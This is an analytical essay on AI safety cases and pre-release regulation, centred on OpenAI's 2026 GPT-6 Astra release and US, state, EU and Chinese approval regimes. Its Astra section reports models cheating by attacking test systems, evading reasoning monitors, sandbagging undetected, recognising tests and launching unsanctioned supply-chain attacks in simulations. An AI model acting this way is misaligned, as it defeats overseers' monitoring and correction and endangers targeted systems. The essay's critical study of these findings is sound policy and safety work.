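Rowan's threshold was invented, and so far most thresholds for AI have been either invented or missing. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues suggest treating a model as unacceptable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its yearly chance exceeds 1 in 5,000. The AI figure is 2,000 times as strict for an event with 20 times as many deaths. However, the British figure is the most risk a regulator should ever tolerate, and operators below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

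When a threshold is very strict, the chance that the developer's argument is mistaken can add more risk than the threshold allows, a problem Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1% chance that its whole argument is mistaken, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in a million, ten times the sample threshold of 1 in 10 million. No current safety case for a frontier model could justify even 99% confidence in its own reasoning, so a developer that claims to have met the sample threshold has probably overlooked this source of error.

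*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a sensible compromise in which companies define how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. This still involves guesswork, but it exposes the guesswork to criticism before a launch date is near.

### Who reviews and who signs

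OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns review and decision-making to different people within the company. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders conducts the review and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to a formal safety case. When a model reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels", staff must develop safeguards and write a safety case for them. The company makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body, also made up of Google's own people, finds the case adequate.

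Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. It now publishes regular risk reports on the dangers its models pose and what it is doing about them, and it provides for outside review in some circumstances. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the company's decisions.

The new version also removed Anthropic's best-known promise, made in 2023, to pause training or deployment if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. *Time* reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

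That argument has some force, since a pause by one company does not reduce the risk from another's model. But it weakens the role of a safety case. Under the old promise, Anthropic said in advance what would happen if it could not show that its measures were adequate. Now, even if a reviewer finds a serious flaw in the safety case, the company may still go ahead because a rival is close behind. OpenAI had made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but that in 2025 the company said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

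### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced its first decision about a "Critical" model in the summer of 2026. Under its framework, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before deployment, a model at the lower "High" level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also meet this requirement during development.

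On 7 August, soon after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, was Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI could add these protections only once it suspected the danger, so Astra's early development went ahead without them. Any rule triggered by a test result has this weakness, which is a reason to test often during training.

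On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical definition and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it began giving a limited set of organisations access to Astra, with paying users to follow over the next few days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The public version refuses advanced requests that the company allows from some vetted security specialists.

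### What OpenAI argued

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is partly a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which went to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the company's leadership. It contains most of the parts of a safety case, though it is not formally one. It sets out two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised action on its own.

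For misuse, OpenAI argued that the model was contained. In tests with prompts designed to trick earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further systems check users' requests and the model's output, and OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Four outside companies looked for ways around the safeguards, and none found one serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and then addressed them.

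For unauthorised action, OpenAI argued mainly that Astra could be trusted. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As a second layer of protection, OpenAI added monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can stop its work. It acknowledged that these might miss misbehaviour or act too late.

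To its credit, OpenAI also published evidence against its own argument, showing that Astra had become harder to monitor. In one set of tests, researchers told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for example without certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can control how it writes its reasoning may also be able to hide things from a monitor that reads it. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

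OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. So when the evidence for containment weakened, the company relied more on trusting the model. But Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, had only three days to test a near-final version. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

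The case also lacks a measurable top claim. OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risk, but gave no estimate of the remaining risk and no threshold to compare it with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, had already said that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. On monitoring, the company promises not to accept further decline beyond "a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but does not say where the limit is.

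None of this proves that the release was a mistake. OpenAI delayed the model, restricted its most dangerous abilities and described the remaining problems in unusual detail. Later that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its process can block a release. But an outsider can't tell from the published argument how close the released model came to being held back.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

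The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both what Astra can do and how it behaves, and its results on behaviour were mixed. According to the system card, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in tests that gave it the opportunity. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor.

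Astra may have attacked only targets that it had correctly recognised as simulated, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about real use. The system card notes this possibility, but adds that other developers' models have made the same judgement and been wrong, and AISI was running further experiments to find out. Another possibility is that Astra learned to behave well only in situations like those in OpenAI's tests. In an update on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

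AISI's results on capability were clearer. In December it published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never defeated it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

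The conditions favoured the models, because a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in earlier testing the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. According to the system card, however, it had no success against fully hardened targets.

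AISI considered its result to support OpenAI's Critical rating. The result confirms the premise of OpenAI's argument, that the model is dangerous without protection, but it doesn't test the conclusion because AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. The December result therefore isn't good evidence that the September release was reckless, or that OpenAI had the risk under control.

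### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo's three days with Astra show why outside reviewers want more access. They can do little to check a company's argument if they have only a short time with the model and see almost none of the internal evidence.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than any developer had before when it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

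OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

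These limits affect the two schemes differently. Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full account of a model's hacking ability or a hole in its safeguards could help attackers. Delay is more serious. If the public learns two months after a launch that an evaluator found a flaw in the argument for releasing the model, the finding can only improve later decisions. An agreed scope also lets the company influence which questions evaluators answer, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to find problems nobody asked them to look for.

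Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank. METR has similar access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish its criticism. The evaluators' reports would be worth more if a regulator or a board had to respond to them before a launch.

### When the argument becomes paperwork

The most notorious failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he condemned the safety case that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence.

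The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became form-filling. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the case without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

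AI developers can make a similar mistake. Much of OpenAI's evidence about Astra shows that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. This comparison is reassuring only if the earlier model was safe enough and the new one is no more dangerous when its protections fail. If a new model's safeguards fail half as often but each failure does four times as much damage, the risk has doubled.

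Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. This is confirmation bias, and it affects honest engineers too. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

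Defenders can reply that a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe. This helps, but a reviewer who works mainly from the developer's document may miss a danger that it leaves out. As a stronger remedy, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a fair point, but a second team might still find what the first had missed. It would need nearly the same access as the developer's staff, which the new evaluators at Anthropic may have.

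Feakins and colleagues argue, more damagingly, that safety cases for AI take their name from an established method but leave out much of its substance. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the moment of deployment, when a developer tests a finished model and reports finding nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the tests are only one check among many. They warn that without this work throughout development, AI safety cases could turn into "paper safety", in which a document simply confirms a decision the company has already made.

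They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are enough. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related gap earlier in the process, where most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If nobody writes a danger down, the safety case can't deal with it, as happened with the Nimrod.

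Some of this criticism expects too much. An engineer can often trace an engine's strength to a choice of material, but nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training decisions with similar confidence. AI will therefore have to rely more than aviation does on tests of the finished product. It is also uncertain how much better the traditional method works. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

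The central complaint is still right, and developers could act on it now by starting the safety case before training. They could record the dangers they expect and what they will do about each, then give reviewers that record along with the final tests. OpenAI moved in this direction in August 2026, when it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and added a test that Astra-class models must pass before staff can use them.

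## Regulatory approval: permission before release

A safety case leaves the deployment decision with the developer unless someone outside the company can reject the case. Under regulatory approval, a regulator has that power. The developer applies, the regulator examines the model, and the developer cannot legally deploy it until the regulator agrees. Governments already control new medicines, airliners and nuclear power stations this way.

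### The case for asking first

Some harms cannot be undone. If a model helps somebody release an engineered virus, damages awarded later will not bring back the dead, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot collect the copies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, points out that liability does not reverse such a catastrophe. Publishing an evaluator's warning about a model also does not stop the developer from releasing it.

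Thalidomide is the classic example of what approval can prevent. In 1960 an American manufacturer applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA knew of only 17 in the United States.

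Two details of that case matter for AI. The law at the time let a company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Kelsey prevented sales only by repeatedly ruling the application incomplete. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for a positive decision. The manufacturer had also sent tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and these tablets caused some of the American injuries. An AI regime that covered only the public launch would similarly miss limited releases and internal use.

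The other argument for approval is that the people who would be harmed should have a say in whether to accept the risk. Rowan, the imaginary developer in the worked safety case, calculated a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance that its model would enable a cyberattack with more than $1 billion of damage. Rowan's directors might think the risk worth taking because the company earns the revenue. The hospitals and power companies that would suffer in an attack never agreed to it. A regulator that answers to an elected government gives them some say, although people in other countries would share the danger without having a vote.

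### From application to appeal

An approval regime needs a rule for when developers must apply. Most proposals use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, because a developer knows the figure in advance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts compute as a first screen but not as a definition of danger, since a little further training can add dangerous abilities without exceeding the compute threshold. She would add capability tests and checks for later changes. A developer should also be able to predict, before it finishes training, whether its model will need a review.

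Rowan would then submit its model, its safety case and the evidence behind it. The regulator would need a version of the model with the safeguards off, to test what it can do, and a version with them on, to test whether the safeguards work.

The regulator could do the testing itself or rely on private evaluators. If developers choose their own evaluator, some will look for the most lenient one. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Khan questions whether a private evaluation industry is needed, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could do the work directly.

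Reviewers also need a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if they miss it. De Mooy would let the developer release the model once the deadline passes, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Treating a missed deadline as approval would give models the weakest review when the regulator is busiest, but treating it as refusal would let a slow or hostile regulator block a model by doing nothing. One compromise would let Rowan offer the model to vetted customers on its own servers after the deadline, but forbid it to publish the weights without a decision.

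De Mooy lists five possible decisions: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Each should come with written reasons. Rowan would probably be allowed to release its model on condition that it served only vetted customers.

After release, Rowan would report incidents and apply again if it changed the model substantially. The regulator could order it to withdraw a model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on Rowan's servers. It can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, because universities, health systems and banks build services on frontier models, and a sudden withdrawal would break those services. Unless the danger is urgent, a regulator should therefore give notice and explain what would restore access.

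Finally, Rowan needs a way to appeal. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that appeals against an industry body's decisions go first to its own board, then to the government agency that supervises it, and then to a federal court. Speed matters more here than in most industries, because a product may be obsolete by the time its developer wins a year-long appeal.

### Three designs from the summer of 2026

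In June and July 2026 the three leading American developers, or their chief executives, proposed different versions of federal review. Anthropic published its framework in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body.

According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Hassabis published the third proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

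| | Anthropic's framework | Hassabis's standards body | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Independent evaluators, with a government agency behind them | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | CAISI |
| Which models? | Those with more than 10²⁵ training operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Those that pass certain scores on the body's benchmarks | "The most capable", with the threshold left open |
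| When? | Regularly, but not necessarily before each release | Up to 30 days before release | Before public release, within a legal deadline |
| What if the deadline passes? | No deadline for a decision | Not specified | The developer may release |
| Can anyone block a model? | Yes, under some of the options, but mainly after a violation | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass | No |

The designs differ most when the evaluator and the developer disagree. Suppose the evaluator estimates the risk of Rowan's model at 1 in 400 and Rowan insists it is 1 in 2,000.

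Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend stronger safeguards. Rowan would have to publish the findings and its response, but could then release the model unchanged. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, Rowan could release it without waiting for findings. OpenAI argues that a good system draws on several sources of expertise and shouldn't depend on one gatekeeper. Khan accepts the aim of avoiding a single government censor, and thinks disclosure and later liability would work for most risks. For catastrophes, she calls the developer's freedom to release anyway the weakest point in the design, because disclosure would not prevent the release and liability would come too late. She adds that the missed-deadline rule removes even the delay when CAISI is overloaded.

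In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, Rowan could also release the model, since the review would be voluntary. Hassabis doesn't say that the body would publish its findings, so the public might learn less about the dispute than under OpenAI's plan. In the second stage, Rowan could not deploy in the US market until the model passed. Hassabis says this stage could follow quickly once the tests have proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that. He also doesn't explain how Rowan could contest a result. Thomas would fill this gap with a process that first seeks a settlement and a fix, and holds formal hearings only in the rare cases that cannot be settled.

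Anthropic's framework would act as a deterrent rather than require permission before release, although it looks the toughest of the three. If an evaluator found that Rowan's model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, that would count as a violation, and the agency could seek a fine, a ban on deploying further models until Rowan fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. But nothing in the recommended provisions would make Rowan wait for the evaluator before releasing. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be up to six months old, so the model in dispute could already be on the market and the ban would apply to its successor.

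Anthropic also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Another would make it sue the developer instead of imposing penalties itself, with temporary orders available in an emergency. These limits would protect Rowan from a hostile official but make mistakes harder to correct. If a qualified evaluator wrongly cleared a dangerous model, an agency bound by the first limit could not intervene.

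Only the second stage of Hassabis's plan is therefore full approval, in which every covered model must pass a review before it reaches the market. The first stage would be much easier to set up because companies could join without a new law, but the companies that most need a review could stay out.

The proposals also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and even then only for the functions that Congress took over. Khan warns that if Congress displaced the state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither level of government would have effective rules.

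### Executive Order 14409 and the stalled regulator

No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The nearest thing is a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

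Trump had abandoned a stronger version in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, the investor and White House adviser David Sacks persuaded him to scrap it in a last-minute call, surprising and displeasing senior officials who had spent months on it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that officials had already rewritten the draft to rule out mandatory licensing, but Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

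The order left most practical questions to a framework due in early August. Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Leader Says Trump 'Too Busy Cashing In' to Regulate AI* reports that an official said the government had completed it, but that industry sources told CNN they had not seen draft details. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organisations have early access to models, although the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

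Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But De Mooy notes that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. Outsiders cannot tell which models the government should have reviewed unless the threshold is public. If the outcomes are secret, a developer could release a model despite a bad review, and its customers might never know.

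The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further weaknesses in the order, which does not define a covered frontier model and relies on existing budgets. Dangerous models could also escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were too short to find the problem.

In July the administration considered a proposal closer to Hassabis's plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes it as an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the regulator would have reported to the SEC. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.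 Hindustan Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to Trump and stalled the plan.

Trump later said that the only AI regulation the country needs is a "strong and smart president". In October he created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027.

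### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to get permission before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

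New York came close to regulating the release decision itself. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers would amend the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law.

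Without the ban, New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly concerns disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York and California now define catastrophic risk identically. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

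New York also requires a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies who is responsible for the model by listing the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the state does not decide whether the model is safe.

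Both states still restrain releases in a weaker way, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Rowan's framework ruled out releasing a model above a certain level of danger and Rowan released one anyway, it would break the law. But the strength of this restraint depends on what Rowan chooses to promise, and Rowan can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

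The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's original law included an audit requirement too, but the amendments removed it. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its procedures over the past year, but it comes too late to stop a particular release, and a developer may launch several models between audits.

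### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models either, but it gives the European Commission more power than any American regulator has. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such models may pose systemic risk, and their developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time it goes on the market, though they can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 working days later.

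The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model for evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

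The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, but the developer does not need its approval before putting the model on sale. A cautious developer might still talk to the AI Office before launch, because a recall would be expensive. A developer that publishes its weights has less to fear from a recall order.

China has the clearest example of a check before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before they offer the public any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China applies this rule broadly to chatbots and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

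*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical standard, specifies the assessment in unusual detail. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

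Registration on this scale shows that a government can review hundreds of services against public pass marks before launch. But the Chinese system mostly checks for risks such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking. The measures also exclude services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, as well as research, so they would miss most internal use.

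### Scope and concentrated power

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made two objections to licensing after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so broad that a single licensing body could hardly cover them. He also fears that approval would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology and invite pressure from both the AI industry and its opponents.

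Regulators can answer the first objection by covering fewer risks. Anthropic limits its plan to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these dangers worse. An agency could refuse a model that helps to build a pathogen without judging whether it gives bad legal advice. This doesn't solve the whole problem, because Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. An agency could set a defensible pass mark for hacking much sooner than for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

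Ball's second objection, that governments can abuse approval for political ends, is harder to dismiss. China's system shows how a government can use approval to control political speech, and an American administration could favour companies whose leaders support it. The usual remedies are public criteria, fast appeals and equal treatment of models with similar abilities. They might not be enough because, as Thomas notes, *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

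But the government can already block a model without a licensing law. In the summer of 2026, officials used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, without a published standard for doing so. A statute could at least specify which dangers justify a block, how long it may last and who can overturn it.

Ball prefers a network of private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would verify developers' safety claims. These organisations would be harder for a politician to control, and several of them could check each other's work. But like the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, they could not stop a launch. Private verification could therefore provide much of the evidence for an approval decision, but someone else would still have to make that decision.

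### Capture by the leading companies

A regulator that relies on the companies it regulates may come to serve their interests. Khan thinks this is most likely to happen through technical details. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its measurements with frontier developers, and whoever defines the benchmark for danger largely decides what the law means in practice. A strict entry test could also keep out new competitors. According to Baker Botts, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition.

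Thomas offers the most detailed defence. In his version of an industry body, independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Developers would elect the industry members together, so no company would have its own seat. The supervising agency would decide which companies had to join. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, which would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget. If the body failed to write a rule the agency had asked for, the agency could write its own.

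These protections are useful, but one could backfire. Thomas would require each new independent member to win majority support from the industry members as well as from the independent ones. He wants people the industry respects, but developers could use this rule to reject anyone likely to be strict. It would be safer to let the independent members choose their own successors and let the supervising agency veto a bad choice.

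The fight over the draft order also complicates the theory of regulatory capture. If the largest companies expected to control an industry-funded regulator, Zuckerberg and Musk would have had less reason to oppose one. They may have feared that rivals would control it instead. The leading companies do not all want the same rules, and a regulator could use their disagreements to learn where a proposed test is too weak or needlessly expensive.

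### Delay

Waiting for approval can itself cause harm. Companies in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, used Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. If a regulator had kept the model from them, those flaws would have gone unfixed for longer. Review can also lag behind a fast-moving industry, and a company that must wait may fall behind foreign rivals that don't need approval.

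How much a review would delay a release depends on when the review starts. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and began releasing it 27 days later, on 3 September. A 30-day review that began with the announcement would have delayed the launch by three days. That is the best case, because OpenAI was still changing the model and its safeguards in August, and a regulator would have wanted to test something close to the final version. A regulator that insisted on 30 days with the finished product could have delayed the launch by most of a month.

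A month is a substantial delay for a product that may last only a few months, but it is short compared with the years that drug approval can take. Early access for defenders would make the delay less harmful, because a hospital or software company could use the model to fix its systems while the public waited. The regulator would need fair rules for choosing these users so that early access did not become a commercial favour.

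Foreign models are a harder case. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until it had passed the same tests. He accepts that determined individuals could still get access to it, but thinks the rule would cover most business use, which accounts for much of the risk. The rule would do little to stop an attacker who runs downloaded weights on private computers.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

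The choice between an agency and an industry body has legal consequences. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that such a body would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. FINRA enforces federal law, but nobody appointed its officers in the way the Constitution requires for people who exercise executive power. The foundation has made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

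This would end a system that has regulated American brokers for decades. A federal appeals court ruled more narrowly in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), holding that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot have the final word. By the same reasoning, an AI standards body might be able to test a model and recommend refusing approval, but a government agency would have to review the refusal before it took effect.

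The agency would also need control over the rules. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law that empowered a private horse-racing regulator, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject but not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. Thomas would give the agency similar control, with limits to stop it from taking over all the drafting.

Morgan's objection does not apply to a government agency whose head the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Congress would still have to give the agency the power to block models, because a president cannot create a general licensing system by executive order. Such an agency is on firmer constitutional ground than an industry body but more exposed to the political pressure that worries Ball.

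The First Amendment could limit either design, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption code. The precedent is weak, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. Publishing weights resembles publishing code more than selling access to a hosted service does. However, people cannot read weights as they would a program, and weights are mainly used to make a computer do things.

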